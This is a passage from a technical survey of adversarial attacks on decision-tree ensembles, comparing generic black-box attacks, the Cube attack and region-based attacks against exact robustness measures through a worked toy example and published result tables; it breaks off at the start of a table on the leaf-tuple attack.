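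Wider probes cross more thresholds, but the result depends on the width. From $x_0$ with $h = 1.5$, the totals are −3 on the right and −6 on the left, so the estimate correctly favours moving right. With $h = 2.5$, the left probe crosses the threshold at −2 and its total is −2, so the estimate favours moving left, away from every adversarial region. The convergence theory for such methods assumes a smooth function, for which the estimate gets more accurate as $h$ shrinks to zero. On a tree ensemble, the estimate becomes zero once $h$ is too small for either probe to cross a threshold.

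### Random search at the corners

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispense with the gradient altogether. Their attack also uses scores, but it only compares them. It works with a fixed radius $\epsilon$:

1. Start by shifting every pixel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, in vertical stripes with random signs.
2. Pick a random square of pixels and set the shift of the whole square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, separately for each colour.
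3. Query the model. Keep the change if it reduces the original class's lead over the best other class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stop at the first adversarial example or when the queries run out.

Every candidate is a corner of the allowed box, except at pixels that would leave the valid range. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose corners because successful l-infinity attacks on images usually change every pixel by the full amount.

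This suits trees much better than tiny probes do. A jump from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$ crosses every threshold in between, so the score often changes. In the toy ensemble with $\epsilon = 3.5$, the four corners have these totals:

| Corner | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.5, −3.5) | (−3.5, 3.5) | (−3.5, −3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | **+1** | −3 | −2 | −2 |

One corner in four is adversarial, compared with only 2.6% of the area of the square.

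The search can still get stuck when each update changes only one feature. From (−3.5, −3.5), raising $x_1$ lowers the total to −3 and raising $x_2$ leaves it at −2. The rule accepts neither, although changing both features would succeed. An accepted update can even lead to this point, since lowering $x_1$ from (3.5, −3.5) raises the total from −3 to −2. Updates that change several features at once help to avoid this. The squares do so for neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring columns in a table of customer or network data may be unrelated.

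A corner can also overshoot an adversarial region. The corner $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ is adversarial at $\epsilon = 4.5$, but at $\epsilon = 5.5$ it lies in the gap between two adversarial boxes. The attack can therefore succeed at one radius and fail at a larger one, even though the larger radius allows every change that the smaller one does.

A success at radius $\epsilon$ proves only that $r^* \le \epsilon$. The attack stops at its first success and doesn't try to shrink the change, so estimating $r^*$ requires running it again at smaller radii. The next section covers the Cube attack, a similar random search designed for trees.

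### Halving the distance to the original input

Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted labels, so an attacker starting at $x_0$ cannot measure progress until the label flips. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump therefore start from a point that is already adversarial, even if it is far from $x_0$, and move it towards $x_0$.

Both use binary search to do this. One end of the segment is adversarial and the other is not, so the search queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Here is what happens in the toy ensemble from the starting point $(7, 1)$, where the total is +3:

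| Query | Point | Total | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.50, 0.50) | −3 | no |
| 2 | (5.25, 0.75) | −3 | no |
| 3 | (6.13, 0.88) | +3 | yes |
| 4 | (5.69, 0.81) | −3 | no |
| 5 | (5.91, 0.84) | −3 | no |

The search converges to $x_1 = 6$, at about $(6, 0.86)$. The l-infinity distance is 6, twice $r^*$.

The segment also passes through the adversarial box where $x_1$ lies in $(4, 5]$, but the first two queries fell on either side of it. Binary search finds a point where the label changes. If the label changes several times along the segment, this point may not be the one nearest to $x_0$.

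Here the search has reached a local minimum of the l-infinity distance, because every nearby adversarial point has $x_1$ above 6. A small move to the left enters the gap $(5, 6]$, where the total is −3 and the point is no longer adversarial. A small move up or down keeps the point adversarial but leaves the largest change at 6.

### Sign-OPT: choosing a better direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, search over directions from $x_0$ instead of points. For a direction $\theta$, they define

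$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\!\left(x_0 + \lambda \tfrac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \ne y_0\right\},$$

where $y_0$ is the original label. This is the distance one has to travel in that direction before the label flips, so the smallest value of $g$ over all directions is the minimal adversarial distance.

The idea comes from an earlier attack called OPT, which *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) also tested on boosted trees. OPT found small adversarial changes on both datasets tested, using about 30,000 queries. The paper presents this as the first evidence that boosted trees are vulnerable, although Kantchelian and colleagues had already measured the exact size of the smallest changes that alter their predictions in 2016.

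OPT estimates the slope of $g$ by comparing its values in two nearby directions, and each value takes a binary search of its own. Sign-OPT saves most of these queries by asking only whether $g$ goes up or down. It adds a small random vector $\alpha u$ to $\theta$ and queries the point at the old distance in the new direction:

$$\text{sign}\big(g(\theta + \alpha u) - g(\theta)\big) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f\!\left(x_0 + g(\theta)\tfrac{\theta + \alpha u}{\|\theta + \alpha u\|}\right) = y_0, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

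If the label at that point has flipped, the boundary in the new direction is closer than before. One query thus replaces a binary search. The attack repeats this for $Q$ random vectors, averages them with their signs, and moves $\theta$ the opposite way:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \text{sign}\big(g(\theta + \alpha u_q) - g(\theta)\big)\,u_q, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\hat g.$$

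It then measures $g$ again by binary search. On neural networks, this took five to ten times fewer queries than earlier attacks of this kind.

The convergence proof assumes that $g$ is smooth, and even then it shows only that the slope of $g$ becomes small, which can happen at a local minimum. In the toy ensemble, $g$ has the following values if we measure length by the l-infinity norm:

| Direction $\theta$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.9) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.2, 1) | (0, 1) |
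|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g(\theta)$ | 4 | 4 | 3.33 | 3 | 3 | 5 | never flips |

The function is flat wherever the feature that crosses the threshold is also the one that has changed most, because turning the ray slightly does not alter the largest change. The sign test is useless there because binary search stops slightly beyond the boundary, so the queried point is still adversarial whichever way $\theta$ turns. Every sign is then −1, and the average is a random vector.

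When the attack starts from $(7, 1)$, binary search also gives a distance of 6 in a direction where $g$ is 4. Cheng and colleagues mention in a footnote that binary search works only in a small local region, and that computing $g$ in general requires a fine-grained search along the ray first. A search in steps of 0.5 would find the box between 4 and 5, but one in steps of 2 could miss it, and an attacker who sees only labels doesn't know how narrow the boxes are.

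With Euclidean length, the flat stretches disappear but the local minima remain. The direction $(1, 0)$ meets the boundary at $(4, 0)$, at distance 4. The best direction leads to $(1, 3)$, at distance 3.16. To move between these points along the boundary, the attack has to go round the corner at $(4, 3)$, at distance 5. Zhang and colleagues show the same problem in a different three-tree ensemble, where the path to a better solution first increases the distance, so a method that accepts only improvements cannot follow it.

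### HopSkipJump: stepping away from the boundary and back

HopSkipJump works on the adversarial point itself. As Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe it, each round has three parts.

The attack first uses binary search to move the current point close to the boundary. The l-infinity version searches over a distance $c$ instead of along a straight line, and limits every feature to within $c$ of its original value. From $(7, 1)$, the search ends at $(6, 1)$, because the second feature has changed by only 1 and the limit never affects it.

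Next, it estimates which way leads deeper into the adversarial region. It queries $B$ points at a small distance $\delta$ in random directions $u_b$ and computes

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is +1 for an adversarial point and −1 for any other. Directions that stay adversarial count positively and the rest count negatively, so the average points away from the boundary. This estimate makes sense only very close to the boundary, since elsewhere all the labels agree.

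Finally, the attack takes a step. For the l-infinity distance, it moves every feature by the same amount $\xi$, up or down according to the sign of that feature's entry in $v$. If the new point is not adversarial, the attack shortens the step until the point is adversarial. The next round starts with another binary search toward $x_0$.

At $(6, 1)$, just to the right of the threshold, a probe is adversarial exactly when it goes right. The first component of $v$ averages about 0.64. The second averages zero, but with a finite number of probes it comes out slightly positive or negative by chance. The sign step ignores this difference in size, so $x_2$ moves as far as $x_1$, in a random direction. The same happens on any face of a leaf box. With 784 pixels, the face determines the sign for one pixel and noise determines it for the other 783.

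In the toy example, this noise can help. The rule that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright analyse makes the first step as long as the current distance, which is 6 here, so the attack lands on $(12, 7)$ or $(12, -5)$ with equal probability. From $(12, 7)$, limiting both features to the same shrinking range leads through $(6, 6)$ and $(4.5, 4.5)$ to $(3, 3)$, and the attack finds $r^*$. From $(12, -5)$, it returns to $x_1 = 6$. Later steps are shorter, and a step of 2 or less from $(6, 1)$ can't get past $x_2 = 3$, so the attack ends at distance 6 whichever sign is drawn.

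The convergence guarantee does not apply here because it requires a score that is twice differentiable and has a non-zero gradient on the boundary. At $x_1 = 6$, the total jumps from −3 to +3, and its gradient is zero on both sides.

### Other starting points

A different start can avoid the gap. Binary search along the straight line from $(2, 5)$ ends at about $(1.2, 3)$, at distance 3, and needs no further optimisation. From $(7, 5)$, it ends at $x_1 = 4$, at distance 4. Running the attack from several starts and keeping the smallest distance gives a tighter bound, but the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of starts.

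Zhang and colleagues tried between 1 and 40 starts, but their main comparison gave Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump only one each. Sign-OPT used 200 queries per round, and HopSkipJump used 100 to 632. On a standard boosted model for all ten MNIST digits, the mean distance was 13.93 times the exact minimum for Sign-OPT and 8.36 times for HopSkipJump. Part of this excess may come from using a single start.

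### A test of forests and XGBoost from 2026

Researchers still test tree models with generic attacks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, from July 2026, runs ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump against random forests and XGBoost models on four security datasets. One contains phishing and legitimate web addresses. The other three, UNSW-NB15, NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, contain records of normal and malicious network traffic.

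The models have 200 trees on the first two datasets and 100 on the others. The study rescales each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and attacks 300 test inputs (120 for HopSkipJump) at ten l-infinity radii from 0 to 0.3.

It summarises each attack with a robustness index,

$$\text{RI} = \frac{1}{0.3}\int_0^{0.3} \text{Acc}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon,$$

where $\text{Acc}(\epsilon)$ is the accuracy under attack at radius $\epsilon$. The index is thus the average accuracy over all radii, and a lower value means that the attack did more damage.

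| Dataset (features) | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | RI, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
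| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

ZOO has little effect on XGBoost on three of the four datasets, as expected, since the slopes are zero inside every box. The values for UNSW-NB15 are less certain because the study's text doesn't match its table. The text gives 0.949 for the forest in one place, and elsewhere a range of 0.97 to 0.99 for XGBoost on all four datasets.

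More queries did not help ZOO. With 48 features, it already had 980 queries per radius, compared with 150 for Square Attack. For XGBoost on the phishing data, the index stayed at 0.920 when the number of steps rose from 20 to 200, and at 0.970 when ZOO estimated slopes for all the features instead of 12% of them. Over five random seeds, the average gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost was between 0.534 and 0.575 on every dataset.

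ZOO did better against the forests. The study attributes this to averaging, which it says makes a forest's boundaries smoother. But a forest's output is just as flat between thresholds as a boosted model's. The forests also had deeper trees, with a maximum depth of 12 rather than 6 on two datasets and 8 rather than 5 on the others. They probably had many more thresholds, so a probe of the same width would cross a threshold more often. The study did not vary depth separately, so its results can't distinguish the two explanations.

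HopSkipJump was weaker than Square Attack in every case. The study suggests that boundary search suffers more when there are many features. The gap between the two attacks on XGBoost is smallest with 10 features (0.056), but it does not grow steadily with more features (0.507 with 43, 0.291 with 48 and 0.456 with 83). The query budget may matter more, since HopSkipJump had only 20 probes in each of its eight rounds, far fewer than the 100 to 632 queries per round that Zhang and colleagues report.

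The adversarial inputs may also be impossible. According to the study, the phishing features have two or three possible values. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 feature is at most 0.5, so after rescaling its two values are at least 2 apart. A change of 0.3 can't turn one into the other and only produces a value that no web address has. The study acknowledges that its attacks ignore such rules, but it calls its results upper bounds on the realistic difficulty of an attack. This is the wrong direction, because rules on the features can only make an attack harder.

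### What a generic attack can establish

The robustness index has a direct connection to $r^*$. Under a perfect attack, the accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs with $r^* > \epsilon$, if inputs that the model already gets wrong count as $r^* = 0$. Averaging this share over the radii gives

$$\text{RI}_{\text{true}} = \frac{\text{mean of } \min(r^*, 0.3)}{0.3}.$$

An imperfect attack misses some vulnerable inputs, so its index is too high. Every index in the table is therefore an upper bound on the true one, apart from sampling error and the coarse grid of radii. For XGBoost on the phishing data, Square Attack gives an upper bound of about 0.11 standard deviations on the mean of $r^*$, capped at 0.3, whereas ZOO gives a bound of 0.29.

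A forest with an index of at most 0.184 on UNSW-NB15 is fragile under this measure, and no better attack could change that conclusion. A high index does not establish robustness, since a better attack might lower it.

This also means that the table doesn't show which model is more robust. On the phishing data, Square Attack gives 0.793 for the forest and 0.362 for XGBoost, but these are upper bounds, so the forest's true value could still be below XGBoost's. On UNSW-NB15, the order depends on the attack, as the forest looks less robust than XGBoost under Square Attack and more robust under HopSkipJump. Showing that one model is more robust than another requires a lower bound for the first that exceeds an upper bound for the second.

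*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* did not compare its results with those of any tree-aware or exact method. Its models have at most 200 trees, though with depths of up to 12, and the integer program has handled 1,000 shallower trees. Running an exact method on even a few dozen inputs would have shown how far the generic attacks were from $r^*$. Other evaluations have included both generic and tree-aware attacks. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) considers the integer program and two attacks designed for trees alongside OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump.

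*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) instead judges its proposed defence by how many queries an attacker needs. The defence works with any kind of classifier and answers each query with a random subset of models. The number of queries is a sensible measure of an outsider's effort, but $r^*$ does not depend on it. A model can take many queries to attack even when its nearest adversarial example is very close.

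The lack of a tree-aware check matters most when the same attack is used to train and test the model. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* retrains its models with adversarial examples from Square Attack, equal in number to 25% of the training set. For XGBoost on the phishing data, the index under Square Attack rises from 0.372 to 0.755. Retraining may have moved thresholds away from the data, which would increase $r^*$, or it may only have made the model harder for Square Attack's random search. On UNSW-NB15, the index for XGBoost also rises by 0.045 under ZOO and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which the study interprets as a sign of genuine hardening. But both attacks were already weak against that model, so their failing slightly more often is little evidence of where the nearest adversarial box is.

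## Two cheaper searches: corners of the allowed box, and boxes that contain training examples

Two attacks from 2019 fall between an exact search, which has to account for every combination of leaves, and a generic attack, which ignores the leaves. The Cube attack doesn't use the tree structure, but it makes jumps large enough to cross the trees' thresholds. The region-based attack uses the leaf boxes, and its fast version searches only regions that contain training examples. The Cube attack and this fast version both give upper bounds on $r^*$.

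### Jumping to the edge of the allowed range

Andriushchenko and Hein wanted to train boosted trees on adversarial examples, so they needed an attack fast enough to run in every round of boosting. They based it on the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes a random change to a single candidate and keeps whichever version is better. In this attack, the better version is the one with the lower functional margin $yF(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label, +1 or −1. The margin is positive when the model is right, so the attack succeeds if it pushes the margin below zero.

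The Cube attack takes a radius $\epsilon$, a number of iterations $N$ and a probability $p$, which is 0.5 by default:

1. Start at the original input and record its margin.
2. For each feature separately, add $2\epsilon$ with probability $p/2$, subtract $2\epsilon$ with probability $p/2$, and otherwise leave it alone.
3. Clip every feature to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and, for images, to the valid range of pixel values.
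4. Query the model. Keep the new point if its margin is lower, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $N$ iterations are done.

A step of $2\epsilon$ spans the whole allowed range, so after clipping, every changed feature sits at one edge of its range.

In the toy ensemble, the correct label is −1 and the margin at $x_0$ is 6. With $\epsilon = 3.5$, if the first proposal raises only $x_2$, it reaches $(0, 3.5)$, where the total is −2. The margin drops to 2, so the attack keeps this point. Raising $x_1$ next gives $(3.5, 3.5)$, where the total is +1, so the attack succeeds.

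If the first proposal lowers $x_1$ instead, the attack moves to $(-3.5, 0)$. This point also has a margin of 2, but no change to a single feature improves on it. The attack then has to raise both features in the same proposal, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening on each try. Over all possible paths, the attack succeeds about 67% of the time within 10 iterations and 85% within 20.

The attack needs one query per iteration and uses only the model's score, so it is a score-based black-box attack. Zhang and colleagues also classify it as black-box, although its inventors designed it for boosted trees. Unlike Square Attack, it doesn't rely on neighbouring features being related, so it suits tabular data as well as images.

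### When a corner is enough

Andriushchenko and Hein's attack searches over points where each feature is at the lower edge of the allowed box, the upper edge or its original value. It starts from the original input, and a feature keeps its original value until the attack accepts a proposal that changes it. The result therefore doesn't have to be a corner of the box, although Andriushchenko and Hein write that it always is.

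They accept the restriction because the radii in their experiments are small. They think a decision region is unlikely to cut through the inside of such a small box without containing any of its corners.

Whether this holds depends on the thresholds. A region of the ensemble is an interval in each feature, and the attack can reach the region only if each of these intervals contains the feature's original value or the lower or upper edge of its allowed range. All of a feature's intervals meet this condition if the allowed range has at most one threshold on each side of the original value. If two thresholds lie on the same side, the interval between them contains none of the three values. Small boxes contain few thresholds, so small radii do help.

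Leaf A2 of the toy ensemble, where $x_1$ lies in $(4, 5]$, is such an interval. It contains a corner only when the radius is greater than 4 and at most 5, so Square Attack could overshoot it at a radius of 5.5.

This does no harm here, because the corner $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ is adversarial for every radius above 3. The corner falls in A1, A2, A3 or A4 depending on the radius, but the total is positive in each case because $x_2$ is above 3 and $x_1$ is above 1. If the attacker can't change $x_2$, however, the attack at $\epsilon = 5.5$ can only try $x_1 = -5.5$, 0 and 5.5, with totals of −2, −6 and −3. It fails however long it runs, although any $x_1$ in $(4, 5]$ would flip the prediction.

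### From a radius to a distance

Like Square Attack, the Cube attack works at a fixed radius, so estimating $r^*$ requires running it at several radii and keeping the smallest at which it succeeds. Binary search is the natural way to choose the radii, halving the radius after a success and raising it after a failure.

In the toy ensemble, a search that starts with a success at 8 next succeeds at 4, where $(4, 4)$ has a total of +1. It then fails at 2 and 3, succeeds at 3.5, and converges to $r^* = 3$.

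A binary search assumes that if an attack fails at one radius, it would also fail at every smaller one. The Cube attack can break this assumption in two ways. First, it can fail by chance. With 20 iterations, the run at radius 4 fails about 15% of the time. The search then tries no radius below 4, so the distance ratio is at least 1.33. More iterations make this less likely.

A narrow leaf box can also make the search miss the true minimum, and more iterations don't help. With $x_2$ fixed, the attack succeeds at radius 8, fails at 4 and 6, and succeeds at 7, so the search converges to 6. The true minimum is now 4. Trying closely spaced radii in increasing order would have found it, but would have taken many more runs.

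An attacker can also improve any successful adversarial point by moving it in a straight line towards $x_0$ until the label is about to change. This moves $(3.5, 3.5)$ to $(3, 3)$ without another run of the attack.

Zhang and colleagues use the Cube attack to estimate minimal distances and give it 20 initial examples per input. They find that it generally does well but warn that it has no guarantee and can be unreliable, for instance on a small breast-cancer dataset.

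### How much the attack misses

At a fixed radius, the error found by the attack is a lower bound on the robust error, and we can compare it with the exact value. Andriushchenko and Hein computed the exact value with the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, using the easier version that only determines whether an adversarial example exists within the radius.

The table shows their results, in per cent, for boosted trees of depth 4 trained in three ways: standard training, training on equal parts of clean inputs and adversarial examples from 10 iterations of the Cube attack, and the authors' own robust training. FMNIST is a collection of clothing images, from which they took sandals and sneakers, and GTS consists of traffic signs.

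| Dataset (radius) | Standard: attack | Standard: exact | Cube-trained: attack | Cube-trained: exact | Robust: attack | Robust: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (0.3) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes (0.05) | 51.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| cod-rna (0.025) | 37.6 | 41.6 | 24.6 | 24.8 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 (0.3) | 59.1 | 90.7 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
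| MNIST, 2 or 6 (0.3) | 89.6 | 89.6 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| FMNIST shoes (0.1) | 84.0 | 99.8 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| GTS, 100 or roadworks (8/255) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| GTS, 30 or 70 (8/255) | 31.1 | 31.4 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

Andriushchenko and Hein conclude that the attack gives tight bounds, which is right for their robust models. They trained 24 of these, at depths 2, 4 and 8. The attack matches the exact error on 16 and is at most 0.9 points below it on the other 8.

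For some of the standard models, the attack misses many breakable images. On the digits 1 and 5, it breaks 59.1% of the test images when 90.7% are breakable, and at depth 2 it breaks 57.5% when 88.5% are breakable. In the first case, someone relying on the attack would think two in five images were safe, when the true share is one in eleven.

Two of the exact figures look doubtful. The paper's main results give 37.6% as the exact error of the standard cod-rna model, but its detailed results give 37.6% for the attack and 41.6% for the exact error. A similar mistake may explain why the attack and exact figures are identical for the standard model on digits 2 and 6. The attack falls 4.5 points short of the exact error on these digits at depth 2 and 17 points short at depth 8, so a perfect match at depth 4 would be odd.

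The attack does much better on robust models partly because of where their thresholds lie. On the digit images, robust training moves nearly all thresholds out of reach of a black or white pixel, so searching the corners is enough. After standard training, however, several thresholds for the same pixel can fall inside the allowed range.

The random search itself could also be the cause. With $p = 0.5$, each proposal changes about half of the 784 pixels. If the current point already has 20 important pixels at the correct edge, a proposal leaves all 20 there with probability $(3/4)^{20}$, or about 0.3%, so late improvements are rare. Square Attack avoids this by changing fewer pixels as it goes on, but the Cube attack keeps $p$ fixed. The published comparison can't separate the two explanations, but running the attack with a smaller $p$ or many more iterations would help.

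The attack in this comparison also had access to the partial ensembles built during training, an advantage that an attacker who can query only the finished model would lack. Andriushchenko and Hein ran it for 20 iterations after every round of boosting, each time starting from the change found in the previous round. The standard model for 1 and 5 has 72 trees, so the attack could run for up to 1,440 iterations in total.

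The Cube-trained models partly learned to resist the Cube attack itself, so testing them with the same attack understates their error. On the signs for speed limit 100 and roadworks, training on Cube examples raises the exact error from 6.0% to 8.4%, while the error under the attack falls slightly, from 5.8% to 5.7%. At depth 8, the Cube-trained model's error under the attack is 6.1%, less than half the exact 13.3%.

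### One small problem per region

The region-based attack of Yang and colleagues works directly with the regions instead of searching at random. It also applies to classifiers other than trees. They call a classifier $(s, m)$-decomposable if one can divide the input space into $s$ convex regions, each described by at most $m$ linear constraints, so that the prediction is constant in each region.

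A single tree with $L$ leaves and depth $D$ is $(L, D)$-decomposable, since each leaf is a region and each test on the path to it is a constraint. For an ensemble of $T$ such trees, each region corresponds to a choice of one leaf per tree, so the ensemble is $(L^T, DT)$-decomposable. The one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example, is also decomposable. Each of its regions contains the inputs closest to one training example, so $n$ examples give $n$ regions.

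The exact attack goes through every region $P_i$ with a different prediction from that of $x_0$ and finds the closest point in it. For the l-infinity distance, this is a linear program:

$$\min_{z,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \in P_i, \quad -t \le z_j - x_{0,j} \le t \;\text{ for every feature } j.$$

Each linear program has $d + 1$ continuous variables for $d$ features and at most $m + 2d$ constraints, so it is easy to solve. The attack returns the closest of all these points. For ordinary trees, the regions are boxes, and the largest gap gives the answer without a solver. The linear program also handles trees that test weighted sums of features.

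On the toy ensemble, the exact attack checks all 11 regions and returns 3. Because it misses no region, 3 is both an upper and a lower bound on $r^*$. Checking every region is infeasible for larger ensembles. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has $32^{100}$ combinations of leaves, about $10^{150}$. The integer program searches the same combinations but can discard large groups of them at once, while the region-based attack has to check them one by one.

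### Visiting only regions with training examples

The approximate version, RBA-Appr, relies on the fact that every training example lies in some region. It works as follows:

1. Among the training examples whose label differs from the model's prediction for $x_0$, find the $s'$ closest to $x_0$.
2. For each of them, look up the region it falls in. Several examples may share a region.
3. Find the closest point to $x_0$ in each region, and return the closest of these points.

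This requires solving at most $s'$ small programs, regardless of the number of trees. Yang and colleagues used $s' = 100$ for forests. The attack needs both white-box access and training data, which is more than any other attack described so far needs.

Suppose the toy ensemble's training data include an example at $(7, 1)$ with label +1. It reaches leaves A4, B2 and C2, as does every point with $x_1$ above 6 and $x_2$ up to 3. The closest such point is at distance 6, so the attack improves on the example's own distance of 7, but the distance it finds is still twice $r^*$.

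An example at $(2, 9)$ works better. It reaches A1, B3 and C2, which together define the nearest adversarial region, and the attack reduces the distance from 9 to 3.

Step 1 can miss the closest region, because the closest example may lie in a different one. Here $(7, 1)$ is closer to $x_0$ than $(2, 9)$ is, so with $s' = 1$ the attack would pick $(7, 1)$ and return 6. A larger $s'$ can prevent this only if the data contain an example in the closest region.

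Choosing examples by label causes another problem, because a model can misclassify its training data. Yang and colleagues argue that the result is always adversarial because each region contains an example with a different label, but the model may not predict that label. If an example at $(0.5, 1)$ had the label +1, the toy model would still predict −1 there. The example lies in the same region as $x_0$, so the attack would report a distance of 0 for a point that isn't adversarial. An implementation has to check the model's prediction in each region, or its distances may not be upper bounds on $r^*$. It would also help to include examples that have the same label as $x_0$ but that the model assigns to the other class, since their regions are adversarial too.

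### Results on single trees and forests

Yang and colleagues compared their attack with OPT, the decision-based attack that preceded Sign-OPT, on nine two-class datasets. They tested single trees and random forests with a maximum depth of 5, but no boosted trees. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and compressed the images to 25 features, so the image distances are measured over those features rather than over pixels. The table gives mean distances over 100 inputs.

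| Dataset | Features | Training examples | Single tree: OPT | Single tree: exact | Forest: OPT | Forest: RBA-Appr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| austr. | 14 | 490 | 0.139 | 0.070 | 0.364 | 0.446 |
| cancer | 10 | 483 | 0.334 | 0.255 | 0.451 | 0.383 |
| covtype | 54 | 2,000 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| diabetes | 8 | 568 | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| f-mnist06 | 25 | 12,000 | 0.134 | 0.079 | 0.206 | 0.188 |
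| f-mnist35 | 25 | 12,000 | 0.185 | 0.115 | 0.188 | 0.246 |
| fourclass | 2 | 662 | 0.197 | 0.137 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| halfmoon | 2 | 2,000 | 0.148 | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.149 |
| mnist17 | 25 | 13,007 | 0.171 | 0.123 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

On forests, RBA-Appr finds smaller changes than OPT on five datasets and larger ones on three. They tie on mnist17 to three decimal places, although the paper counts this as a win for OPT. This is a modest result for RBA-Appr, since it uses the whole model and the training data, while OPT uses only the model's predicted labels.

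It also gives little information about $r^*$, because an exact attack was infeasible on these forests. On single trees, OPT's mean distance is between 1.3 and 2 times the exact one, so an attack that roughly equals OPT on a forest may also be far from the exact distance.

Yang and colleagues' defence removes training examples until no two with different labels are close together, then trains a model on the rest. They evaluate it by dividing the mean attack distance on the new model by that on the old one. For single trees they use exact distances, so ratios of 1.19 to 4.51 show a real gain in mean robustness on the inputs they tested. For forests they report ratios of 1.04 to 3.59, but both distances are upper bounds, so the ratio is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true one. If RBA-Appr also takes its examples from the reduced training set, the defence has removed some of the examples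 that would lead the attack to nearby regions, so a larger distance could come partly from a weaker attack.

### When regions outnumber the data

RBA-Appr can search at most one region per training example, even if $s'$ covers the whole training set. How much it misses depends on how many regions contain no training example.

In a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, each region is the cell of one training example, so every region contains one. Yang and colleagues ran the exact and approximate versions of their attack on these classifiers, and the approximate distances were at most about 4% larger than the exact ones.

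In a forest, by contrast, if each feature has 20 distinct thresholds, they cut a space with two features into 441 cells, and 2,000 examples can fill a good part of them. With 25 features there are about $10^{33}$ cells, and almost all are empty. Consistent with this, RBA-Appr beats OPT by 16% and 18% on the two datasets with two features. But it also beats OPT on covtype, which has 54 features, so the pattern is loose.

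More trees also make each region smaller, which hurts the attack even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose we add two trees to the toy ensemble. One splits $x_1$ at 6.9 and the other splits $x_2$ at 8.5, and both give −0.1 on the left and +0.1 on the right. These values are too small to change the sign of any total, so every prediction stays the same and $r^*$ is still 3. But the region around $(7, 1)$ now starts at $x_1 = 6.9$, and the region around $(2, 9)$ starts at $x_2 = 8.5$. With these two examples, the attack now returns 6.9 instead of 3.

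As the regions shrink around the training examples, the attack's result approaches the distance to the nearest example of another class. For images this is a poor bound, because two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so their distance is close to 1. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues report a mean distance of 0.983 for RBA-Appr on a standard boosted model for all ten digits, compared with an exact mean of 0.014.

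*Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) restricts its search in the same way, to "live" regions, which contain at least one data point. This makes the search fast enough for interactive use in some cases. It also suits explanations, because someone refused a loan wants a realistic alternative, and regions that contain data are more likely to be realistic. That second benefit does not apply to $r^*$, because its definition counts every input that the model classifies differently, whether or not it resembles the data.

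## The leaf-tuple attack

The fast version of the region-based attack searches only regions that contain a training example. LT-Attack, which Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2020, needs no training data. It starts in any adversarial region and looks for one closer to the original input among the regions that differ from it in one tree's leaf. It moves there and repeats the search until no single leaf change gives a closer adversarial region. Every region it visits is adversarial, so even an interrupted run gives an upper bound on $r^*$, but no run gives a lower bound.

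### Changing one leaf

The search measures each leaf tuple by the distance from $x_0$ to the tuple's region, taken as the largest gap over all features. The starting point's position within its region therefore doesn't matter. In the toy ensemble, the search assigns the point $(2, 9)$ a distance of 3 because the nearest part of its region is 3 away from $x_0$.

The Hamming distance between two tuples is the number of trees in which their leaves differ. The neighbours of a tuple are all the valid tuples at Hamming distance 1. The starting point $(7, 1)$ reaches A4, B2 and C2, and there are six ways to change one of these leaves:

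| Change | New region | Total | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
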